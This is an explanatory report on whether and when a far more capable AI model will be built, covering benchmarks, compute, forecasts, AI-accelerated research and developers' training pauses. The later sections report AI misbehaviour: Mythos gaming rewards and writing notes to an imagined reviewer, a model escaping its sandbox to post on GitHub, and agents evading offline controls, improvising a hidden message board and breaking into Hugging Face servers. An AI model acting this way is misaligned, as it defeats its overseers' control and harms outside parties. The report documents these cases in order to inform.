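# Will a much more capable AI model be built, and how does competition affect when and how safely?

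## What would count as a much more capable model, and who could build it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, the leading examples are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 family. People use them to write software, analyse data and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Roughly a dozen companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make models at or near this level, and the leaders have been replacing their best model every few months.

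Whether a far more capable model is built depends on what is technically possible and on what developers choose to do. Bloomberg (2026) reported that during 2026 OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and held back an update to its flagship. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have said it would make sense to pace development, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, but each has rivals that may not slow down.

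### How developers make a frontier model

Building a much more capable model starts with a very large computer and vast amounts of text and other data. In pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of one) and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to improve the predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that this stage creates the model's underlying abilities, many of them hard to foresee, and that later stages mostly draw them out.

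Reinforcement learning (RL) is the most important of those later stages. The developer gives the model tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, scores the results, and adjusts the model to make whatever led to success more likely. Pachocki concedes that newer methods make the two stages less distinct.

The developer's own staff then test the model, and sometimes outsiders do too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 to three external evaluators before release, including the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Around the same time, a company can begin internal deployment, in which its own employees use the model, often to write code and run AI research. The last step is release, which can be open to many customers or limited to a few. Any paying subscriber can use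 Fable 5.2. Organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model without some of the safeguards. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

A developer can stop at any of these points. It can decline to start pretraining, which saves most of the money and leaves no model behind. It can pause a run and resume it later. OpenAI, for example, resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. Or it can finish a model and not sell it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company considered not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. By then the developer has spent the money, and it still has a model that staff can use or engineers can improve.

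### Four outcomes behind one question

"Will it be built?" runs together four outcomes that call for different evidence.

The best evidence that nobody can build a much more capable model would be several developers greatly increasing their data and compute (the calculation used to train or run a model, or the chips that supply it) and seeing almost no gain. A lasting shortage of chips, electricity or money would also be good evidence. One disappointing training run at one company proves little, because outsiders can't tell a design mistake from a hard limit.

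*Somebody could build it, but nobody trains it.* A developer with the chips, money and methods would have to decide not to start, and outsiders would need some way to confirm that its hardware was being used for something else. A company's silence is poor evidence that it is holding back, since a company that was stuck would also publish nothing. If another developer with similar means later succeeded, that would show that the first had chosen not to build the model.

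*A developer trains it but doesn't release it.* The signs would be company disclosures, leaks, reports from evaluators with access, or results too good for any model on sale. This already happens on a smaller scale. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first *externally released* model to reach "High" on its test of how far a model can speed up AI research. That wording is consistent with an unreleased model having reached "High" earlier, but it doesn't establish that one did.

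*A developer trains it and releases it.* This case is easy to judge because outsiders can run the model and score it. Narrow releases such as Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber are an intermediate case because only some customers have the model.

So a year without a striking new product would be consistent with any of the first three outcomes. These outcomes also carry different risks. A model that no customer uses can still do AI research inside the company and misbehave on its network.

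### Three yardsticks

**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** is a single score per model, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from all the results. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more ECI points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it takes about 35. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily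 by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only differences between ECI scores are meaningful.

A single score hides how much a model's ability varies between subjects. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Developers can also tune a model to the tests. And good test results don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

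The scores also depend on the method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change meant to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results now depend on how Epoch handles perfect scores. The formula can never yield exactly 100%, so Epoch enters such a score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to a model about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with about 22 points for 99%. The full calculation uses many results and allows for noise, which should reduce the effect. But the objection matters most for the strongest models, because they have the most near-perfect scores.

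**METR's time horizon** measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs the model on the same tasks. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

A time horizon is easier to picture than an index, but succeeding half the time is a low bar for anyone who wants to delegate a job without supervising it. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. The more immediate problem is that METR is running out of long tasks. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set, and a much more capable model would score well above that.

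**Log-perplexity** measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, dropping the minus sign, and averaging over all tokens. Suppose a model gives the four actual tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4. The resulting values are 0.69, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.92, and their average is 0.80. Undoing the logarithm gives a perplexity of about 2.2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely options. If a better model raises only the 0.25 to 0.5, the log-perplexity falls to 0.63.

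OpenAI has published this figure for its own models from GPT-3.5 onwards, and Pachocki wants developers to use it, along with other measurements, in setting shared limits. He acknowledges that the figure corresponds to no task anyone cares about, and that nobody knows how low it can go, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. It also leaves out whatever a model gains after pretraining, and those gains are large. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while Epoch AI's ECI rose from 126 to 153.

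Comparing companies is even harder because, as Mint explains, two perplexity figures are comparable only if they come from the same data, split into tokens in the same way. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average error per token is higher even if it predicts the whole passage equally well.

### The working definition

A *much more capable model* here means one that scores at least 17 ECI points above the best model released by early December 2026. That is the gap between GPT-5, which scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167. The threshold was chosen for this reference, and neither Epoch nor any developer uses it. Epoch has also published a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which would make the gap 16, but the one-point difference is not important.

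Under the formula, a 17-point gain would raise a model's score from 20% to about 90% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, and from 20% to 49% on one with WeirdML's. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation still held, 17 points would mean a horizon about ten times as long. A 17-point lead would also be much larger than the measurement error. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from about 159 to 166, so a lead of two or three points would be hard to interpret.

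Newer releases have already raised the baseline. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the ECI, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The bar is therefore 184 plus the lead of the better of those two over GPT-6 Astra. Fixing the baseline's date matters because if the baseline rose with every release, a series of two-point improvements could add up to a very large gain without any single model counting as much more capable.

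### Who could build it

| Developer | Country | Newest released model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Neon (by late November 2026) |
| Meta | United States | Muse Ember (November 2026) |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
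| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max (August 2026) |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash (by September 2026) |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 (by September 2026) |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September 2026) |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the most likely to build a much more capable model first, and which of them leads depends on the test. In mid-November, Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score (PYMNTS). Two weeks later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of commercially valuable work but rated it poor at software engineering. Meta's newest model, Muse Ember, is a cheap model for repetitive tasks, so it doesn't show what Meta can do at the frontier.

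The Chinese developers trail the American leaders, and their rows are the most likely to be out of date, because Kan and colleagues also reviewed new Chinese models in late November. Baidu also released a lower-cost open-weight model that month, which anyone can download and run. The later summer and September entries are based on press coverage: 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (August 2026) for xAI, SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) for Xiaomi and Z.ai, and VentureBeat's *Better than DeepSeek* (September 2026) for DeepSeek.

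### Races and safety investment

An *AI race* is a situation in which developers or states gain from being first and adjust their speed to their rivals'. This adjustment is hard to observe. Bloomberg says OpenAI and Anthropic are in a "heated battle" and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. That timing is consistent with a race, but also with each company releasing models when they are ready. To tell which it is, we would need evidence that one of them changed a date or shortened a test because of what the other was doing.

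*Safety investment* means the money, staff, compute and time that a developer devotes to making a model safe rather than more capable or earlier to release. It includes the weeks that outside evaluators spend examining a finished model and any pause in training while engineers rebuild the safeguards. Some investment is hard to classify. Teaching a model to stay within its instructions makes it both safer and a better product, so a developer under commercial pressure has its own reasons to do it. The developer has much less commercial reason to do safety work that customers never notice.

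## Can such a model be built, and when do forecasters expect it?

No known technical limit rules out a gain of 17 ECI points in the next year or two. METR, an outside organisation, studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results from unreleased models. It saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and that its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the work. Anthropic cut the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so the public can't check it. Other developers may also face different bottlenecks.

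### Chips, electricity, memory and money

A frontier training run uses a huge number of chips that constantly exchange results, so they must be in one place or at a few sites with very fast links between them. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site can power roughly half a million chips. But xAI isn't one of the three developers most likely to build a much more capable model first, so having the largest site isn't enough to put a developer in the lead.

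Training also competes for chips with testing research ideas and running the models already on sale. OpenAI expects compute to limit its research more as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Electricity mainly limits how fast any one site can grow. Colossus 2 already needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and power stations and grid connections usually take longer to build than data centres. Developers can generate their own power or split a training run across several sites, but both cost money, and splitting makes training less efficient.

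Memory is a separate constraint. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor so that the processor doesn't have to wait for data. A model with two trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up two terabytes, far more than a single chip carries, and each long task it works on needs more. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of this memory. A shortage would probably do more to limit how many customers can use a very large model than to stop a developer from training it.

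All of this takes money, and so far companies have had plenty. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Two more years of growth at that rate would take the total to about $2.3 trillion a year, which investors are unlikely to fund without much higher revenue. But a model trained in 2027 will run mostly on data centres that companies have already built or ordered, so a loss of investor confidence would hold back later models more.

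### Data and better methods

Pretraining depends mostly on text that people have written, and the supply of good new text grows slowly. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit where a computer can check the answer, as with formal proofs and many programming tasks, because the developer can generate as many exercises as it likes. The technology writer Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, therefore expects superhuman performance in such subjects, but points out that even the strongest models need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from experience. A shortage of data would then show up first in work that is hard to check, which benchmarks mostly leave out.

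Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If researchers find a method that needs half the compute for the same result, the developer's existing cluster can do the work of one twice its size. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity in a comment that thezvi quotes, thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from such gains. The supply of ideas that still work at full scale limits these gains. Nobody knows in advance how many such ideas there are, and testing them takes compute too.

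### Did scaling stall in 2025?

In 2025, many people thought developers could no longer make much more capable models. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released that February, disappointed users who had expected a large improvement. GPT-5 followed in August and used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If more compute still produced large improvements, it seemed odd that OpenAI hadn't used more. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected some of the press reaction. *New Scientist* took GPT-5's modest gains as a sign of slowing progress, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

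Obsolete replied that critics had compared GPT-5 with rivals that were only a few months old, whereas GPT-4 had looked impressive beside much older systems. On one composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.

As sceptics said, OpenAI's pretraining seems to have grown little after GPT-4, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, but capability kept rising because developers found gains elsewhere. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that the year's improvements had come largely without bigger training runs. Over roughly ten months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, rose from about 5% to 25%, and the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark from about 10% to 25%. By then, all the major developers were using reinforcement learning to improve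 their models' reasoning. A company will put money into a new method that gives better returns whether or not the old one has reached a limit.

Then pretraining started improving again, beginning with GPT-5.3 according to thezvi. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Pachocki still called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 17 ECI points above GPT-5. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute.

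The 2025 argument failed as a forecast because its supporters mistook a real pause in one stage of training for a limit on the whole process. Outsiders couldn't have known then that work already under way at OpenAI would succeed a year later. The next time a company's models stop improving for a while, outsiders again won't know whether work under way there will succeed.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

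Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining record on 22 November 2026, with only a few values in the text and the rest in a chart. The table also includes the one comparable figure from another company. The last column gives the perplexity, calculated by undoing the logarithm.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
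| Unnamed OpenAI research model | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

OpenAI associates these seemingly tiny differences with large changes in what its models can do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. The model at 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems that the company had been giving its models for more than a year. Reaching the range that Pachocki highlights would take a further drop of 0.06 to 0.08, about the same as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He doesn't claim to know what new abilities would appear.

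It isn't clear how much of this the lower error explains. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but notes that the models were improving in many ways at once, so the correlation doesn't show that better prediction caused the jump. Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The test data is also narrow, because OpenAI measured how well the models predict its own internal codebase. A model could get better at that just by training on more similar code.

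Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve (years of little change, then a sudden fall) comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data, meaning data kept out of training for use as a test. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it didn't correct for that change, the early and late values aren't on the same scale. Ord's doubt is a good reason not to extend this curve into 2027. It does less to weaken the claim that models improved sharply in 2026, because the ECI shows a large gain and doesn't use perplexity.

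Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says Microsoft's figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because his team used OpenAI's evaluation data, with permission, and the same tokenizer. He puts MAI-2 Base in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is right, a company outside the leading three can pretrain a model not far behind OpenAI's. For companies with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggests reporting the error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on token length.

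### How much AI contributes to AI research

AI itself could change the pace of development more than any other input. If models speed up the work of building their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, has the most detailed public figures. The company estimates that its coding agents (models that carry out a job on a computer by themselves) went from completing 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied a lot by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

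OpenAI warned that some of the rise in its agents' success rate may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If researchers have learnt which tasks agents do well, the rate will go up even if the agents don't improve. They could also be handing over harder tasks, which would push the rate down.

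When OpenAI asked the researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. By October, agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more activity doesn't by itself show that science is moving faster. The important ideas still came mostly from people. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

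METR tried to measure the effect on the pace of progress directly. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, it found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help.

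The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. The remaining evidence is weaker. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight because people had answered quickly and a speedup for one person doesn't translate directly into the same speedup for the company. METR also warned that its index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had by mid-July may already have crossed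 the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

The speed-up has other possible explanations. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that Anthropic was catching up with the leaders for part of the period, which is easier than advancing when already in the lead. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This makes the 80% estimate look shaky, though it doesn't directly contradict METR, whose confident finding concerns training compute and not everything else that money can buy.

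Naam mainly objects that benchmarks give a false picture of real work. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes, even after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give lengths 33 and 41 times as long. But these figures measure how long agents can work unsupervised. A researcher who checks the results can still save a lot of time with an agent that fails half the time, and Anthropic told METR that its gains come mainly from AI assisting people. The pace of progress could therefore have doubled even if agents can reliably do only short tasks on their own.

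Naam's case against a *self-sustaining* acceleration seems stronger. In his essay on diminishing returns, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, one unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce r further units, those produce r² more, and so on. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. If the loop has a fifth of the strength it needs, r is 0.2 and the total is 1.25, so feedback adds a useful 25% but doesn't sustain itself. If r reaches 1, the total grows without limit. Naam's own model is more detailed, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

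The work that agents do badly also slows the whole process. If AI made 60% of a research project instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the project would finish only 2.5 times as fast. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time. But Pachocki thinks AI could cause a sudden burst of discoveries in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one he saw in mathematics. The disagreement is about whether models will start to supply good research ideas, and GPT-6.2 Astra provides too little evidence to settle it.

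### Extending the trend to 17 more points

A much more capable model doesn't need a self-sustaining loop. It only needs the recent trend to continue for a little over a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in early September 2026, and 17 more points would make 184. Epoch AI puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The distance from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16. The calculation is then:

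17 ÷ 16 = 1.06 years, or late September 2027

17 ÷ 14 = 1.21 years, or late November 2027

Other assumptions about the pace spread the dates out much further.

| Assumed pace | Points a year | When the best model reaches 184 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly the pace before April 2024 | 8 | October 2028 |
| Epoch's trend since late 2024 | 14 | late November 2027 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 16 | late September 2027 |
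| 1.9 times Epoch's trend | 27 | late April 2027 |

The April date applies METR's estimate for Anthropic to the whole industry, which probably overstates the industry's pace. If the whole frontier had been advancing that fast, it should be visible in the public record, but OpenAI's 16.4 is only slightly above Epoch's 14.

The working definition sets the bar slightly above 184, and each point by which the newest models lead GPT-6 Astra makes the expected date three to four weeks later. With a two-point lead, for example, the range would be mid-November 2027 to mid-January 2028 instead of late September to late November 2027.

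Several things could make the extrapolation wrong. Developers could decide to slow down, which the trend line doesn't account for beyond the short pauses of 2026. Progress from pretraining could stall again, as it did after GPT-4, just as reinforcement learning runs out of easy gains. Near-perfect scores could make the index unreliable at the top. If models began to contribute important research ideas, the date could be months earlier.

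The dates are also for released models, and a company may have such a model well before the public does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learnt of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi says the case for a general acceleration depends on unreleased models, because the public ones alone fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

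### What forecasters expect

Most of the well-known forecasts concern later and more dramatic events than a 17-point gain on the ECI, and none is about that gain itself. Their dates therefore aren't estimates of when the same event will happen.

The closest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At five ECI points per doubling, a 17-point gain is 3.4 doublings, which would take 14 to 15 months and finish between late October and mid-December 2027. This agrees well with the ECI extrapolation, but the two are hardly independent because they draw on many of the same models and benchmarks. The original *AI 2027* scenario also had AI completing tasks of more than a year by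 the end of 2027. thezvi considers METR's findings several months ahead of that scenario, while Naam calculates that it overstates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. thezvi is looking at how fast AI speeds up research, whereas Naam is looking at what an agent can finish alone.

In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first is a single system that can pass a fairly easy test of humanlike conversation and do well on a few other tasks, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second must also pass a much harder conversation test and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car, so someone could expect a huge gain in software by 2027 and still accept the 2032 date.

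The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records (superforecasters) about an even more demanding milestone, artificial general intelligence. It defines this as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A much more capable model could arrive in 2027 without contradicting either estimate, because a gain of 17 ECI points is far short of outperforming professionals in every such occupation.

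People closer to the companies expect more progress sooner. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection relies on data that Anthropic collected about itself over a short period.

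The ECI extrapolation, the AI Futures doubling time and Todd's projection all assume that developers carry on roughly as they have, with no deliberate slowdown longer than those already in the data. OpenAI's target assumes that the company keeps working towards it. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute ask when something will happen, so a careful respondent should allow for pauses, regulation and war as well as technical difficulty, but the medians don't show how much respondents allowed for them. METR's 12-month outlook covers only whether Anthropic could keep improving its models, not whether it would choose to.

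## What happened when developers paused or shelved a model?

These forecasts mostly assume that developers won't slow down for long, and so far they haven't. The training pauses that have ended lasted between 11 days and about six weeks. Companies have kept finished models from the public for longer, sometimes for months. The first three rows of the table are commercial or technical cases, and the rest are safety cases.

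| Developer and model | What stopped | Stated reason | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | Developers' access | Cost, compared with GPT-4.1 | Permanent from July 2025 | GPT-4.1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth | Release | Too little improvement, according to press reports | Permanent | Muse Spark, April 2026 |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Pro | Release | Unclear | Permanent | Gemini 4 |
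| Anthropic, Mythos | Release | Safety | About 4 months, February to June 2026 | Release |
| Anthropic, RL environments | Changes to them | Cheating and faulty tasks | About a month, from April 2026 | A rebuilt system |
| OpenAI, model for long tasks | Internal use | Attempts to leave its sandbox | Unknown | Limited use resumed |
| OpenAI, models meant for release | RL training | Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | 2 weeks, summer 2026 | Training resumed |
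| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | Training | The same | 10 to 39 days | Restarted 28 August |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Parts of development, and release | Hacking ability | 27 days | Release from 3 September |
| Anthropic, unreleased models | Hacking tests and higher-risk RL | Break-ins by Claude | Up to several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, most capable models | RL training and internal use | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Resumed 1 October |
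| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Overstepping its authorised scope | Cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later |
| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | Higher safety standard | At least 6 weeks | Start planned for January 2027 |
| Anthropic, newer models | General release | Safeguards not ready | Still in force at the end of November | Not yet known |

### Models dropped for cost or quality

OpenAI ended developers' access to GPT-4.5 in July 2025, four and a half months after releasing it. When the company announced GPT-4.1 that April, it said the newer model matched or nearly matched GPT-4.5, or did better, on many important tasks at a much lower cost.

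Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still training. It had nearly two trillion parameters, and Meta had already used it to train one of the smaller Llama 4 models through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released Behemoth, and a year after the preview it launched Muse Spark instead.

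Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (October 2026). The company kept updating its cheaper Flash models and announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Shelving the model looks like a product decision, but that is a guess based on what Google released next.

### Safety delays before the summer of 2026

OpenAI had delayed releases for safety reasons before. According to mtslive's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared malicious uses, and delayed GPT-4 for seven months to test its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). Both decisions concerned release, and OpenAI could keep training other models.

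In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model was learning to earn rewards without doing the task properly, and had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" even when the task didn't mention one. Engineers went back to a saved copy from before the habit appeared, changed the tasks and continued training.

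In April, Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on changes to its RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Staff were producing environments faster than the review system could check them. Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and put them back only after fixing them.

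Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had withheld Mythos from the public from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after it repeatedly looked for ways out of its sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). In one test described by OpenAI, the model spent an hour finding a weakness and used it to post its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The company later allowed limited use under new controls. That use had been going on for several weeks when OpenAI disclosed these events in July, according to IT Brief.

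### The Hugging Face breach and the first pause in training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills, and agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They got around the controls meant to keep them offline, shared their discoveries on a message board they had improvised, and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

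OpenAI had already interrupted the tests once. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed an internal software service. The company closed some security holes, rebuilt the service by 8 July and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board running the same day. The people leading the response didn't know about the earlier board, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May. The pause hadn't helped, because OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood what had gone wrong.

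On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were linked to the attack. It shut down the container service it used for training that day, according to Help Net Security. It also quarantined the research model's weights (trained parameters) and temporarily stopped frontier models on its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet.

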